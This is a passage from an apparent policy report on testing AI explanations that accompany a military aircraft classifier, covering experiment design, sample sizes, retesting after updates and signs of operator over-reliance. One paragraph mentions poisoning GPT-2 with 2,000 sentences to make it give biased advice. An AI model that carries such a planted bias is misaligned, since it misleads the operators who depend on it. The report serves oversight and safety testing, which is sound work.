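The display-only condition measures how well operators perform without help. The difference between the other two conditions measures the effect of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues showed each student the answer and then the explanation in stages, which requires fewer people, but separate groups are safer here. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments on whether people who have worked with a biased AI go on to make its mistakes without it. If operators do the same, the unaided performance of those who have already used the classifier would no longer be a reliable baseline.

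*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures the value of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. For weapons, this single number is not enough. Suppose the test gave these invented results:

| How often operators fire | Label alone | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft, correctly labeled | 80% | 90% |
| Harmless aircraft, wrongly labeled hostile | 30% | 40% |

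If the test used equal numbers of correct and false alerts, accuracy would be 75% in each condition, and the explanation would seem to have no effect. But with the 80 correct and 200 false alerts in the earlier calculation, the explanation would lead operators to stop eight more attackers and fire on 20 more harmless aircraft. The ministry has to report the two changes separately and decide before the test how many wrong engagements it would accept. It should also count the hostile aircraft that operators let through because of a wrong "harmless" label.

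Evaluators can use the same tracks to test whether explanations are faithful, but these tests cannot replace tests with operators, because a faithful explanation can still lead to a wrong engagement.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the ministry wants to detect a rise in wrong acceptances from 30% to 40%. The usual standards are 5% significance, which limits false alarms, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. For two separate groups, the number of judgments needed in each is approximately:

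n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With rates of 0.30 and 0.40, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 353 judgments of wrong labels in each condition.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, but they aren't if each operator makes many. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would overrely in the second, so twenty judgments by one trusting operator contain less information than one judgment each by twenty operators. To correct for this, the ministry should multiply the number the formula gives by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong labels each operator judges and ρ measures how alike one operator's judgments are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes 20 wrong labels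 per operator.

| ρ | Judgments per condition | Operators per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | 18 |
| 0.1 | about 1,020 | 52 |
| 0.2 | about 1,690 | 85 |

A small pilot would be enough to estimate ρ. The analysis also has to allow for repeated judgments by the same participant, as Buçinca and colleagues did with a statistical model that treated each participant as a separate source of variation. It has to treat tracks the same way, because one very confusing airliner shown to every operator could produce most of the errors.

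Wrong labels should also be fairly rare, or operators will learn to distrust the classifier more than they would in service. If 12% of labels are wrong, matching the share of events on which Skitka's aid failed, an operator has to judge about 167 tracks to see 20 wrong labels. At ninety seconds each, that takes just over four hours. With ρ at 0.1, the three conditions need 156 operators, which makes the exercise large but still a small burden compared with the harm of shooting down an airliner.

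A test of this size can miss smaller effects. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 independent judgments per condition. "No significant difference" is therefore a poor standard for approval. A better standard would be to set the largest acceptable rise in advance and approve the model only if the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below that limit.

### Repeating the test after each update

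A test result applies only to the version that the operators used. Adam and colleagues needed just 2,000 short example sentences to make GPT-2, an early language model trained on eight million web pages, give consistently biased advice. A supplier could cause a smaller shift by accident, and the new version might write as fluently as the old one. A change to the model's instructions or data can matter as much as a new model.

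Repeating the full test for every update would rarely fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models. A quicker first step is to run the old and new versions on the same stored tracks and compare which facts their explanations include and omit, and how often they use forbidden wording. If the explanations differ significantly, operators should judge them again before the new version enters service. The old version can stay in use until then.

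Expert ratings could help with the comparison. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues had people rate 240 model responses, including some about whether to engage or withdraw from a ship. In 14.6% of cases, the response seemed clear, plausible and useful but gave little indication of its sources or assumptions. A ministry would most want to find responses like these. But the raters agreed only weakly about how well responses showed their basis (0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a small change in scores after an update could come from the raters rather than the model.

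### Signs that the role has widened

The role can widen without any change to the software, if crews begin to treat explanations as decisions. Routine logs can provide early warning:

- Operators open the source data less often, or close it too quickly to have read it.
- The time between the explanation and the decision falls.
- Operators disagree with the classifier less often, although it has not become more accurate.
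- Operators ask the model what they should do, or which track is most urgent.
- Headquarters copies the model's sentences into orders and reports without the sources.
- Commanders cut the staff or training that crews need to read the radar without help.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. Operators may open fewer sources because they have learned which ones matter, and they may object less often because the classifier has improved. A ministry can check whether this is so by planting wrong labels and outdated sources in training sessions. If operators open fewer sources but still catch the planted mistakes, they have probably become more efficient. If they also miss more of the mistakes, they are relying on the explanation for part of the decision.

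A commander who depends on the system's speed has a reason to dismiss a bad test result. Before deployment, the ministry should therefore set the thresholds for switching the explanations off and give an office outside the unit the authority to do it. Crews need regular practice without the explanations, or switching them off will itself be dangerous.
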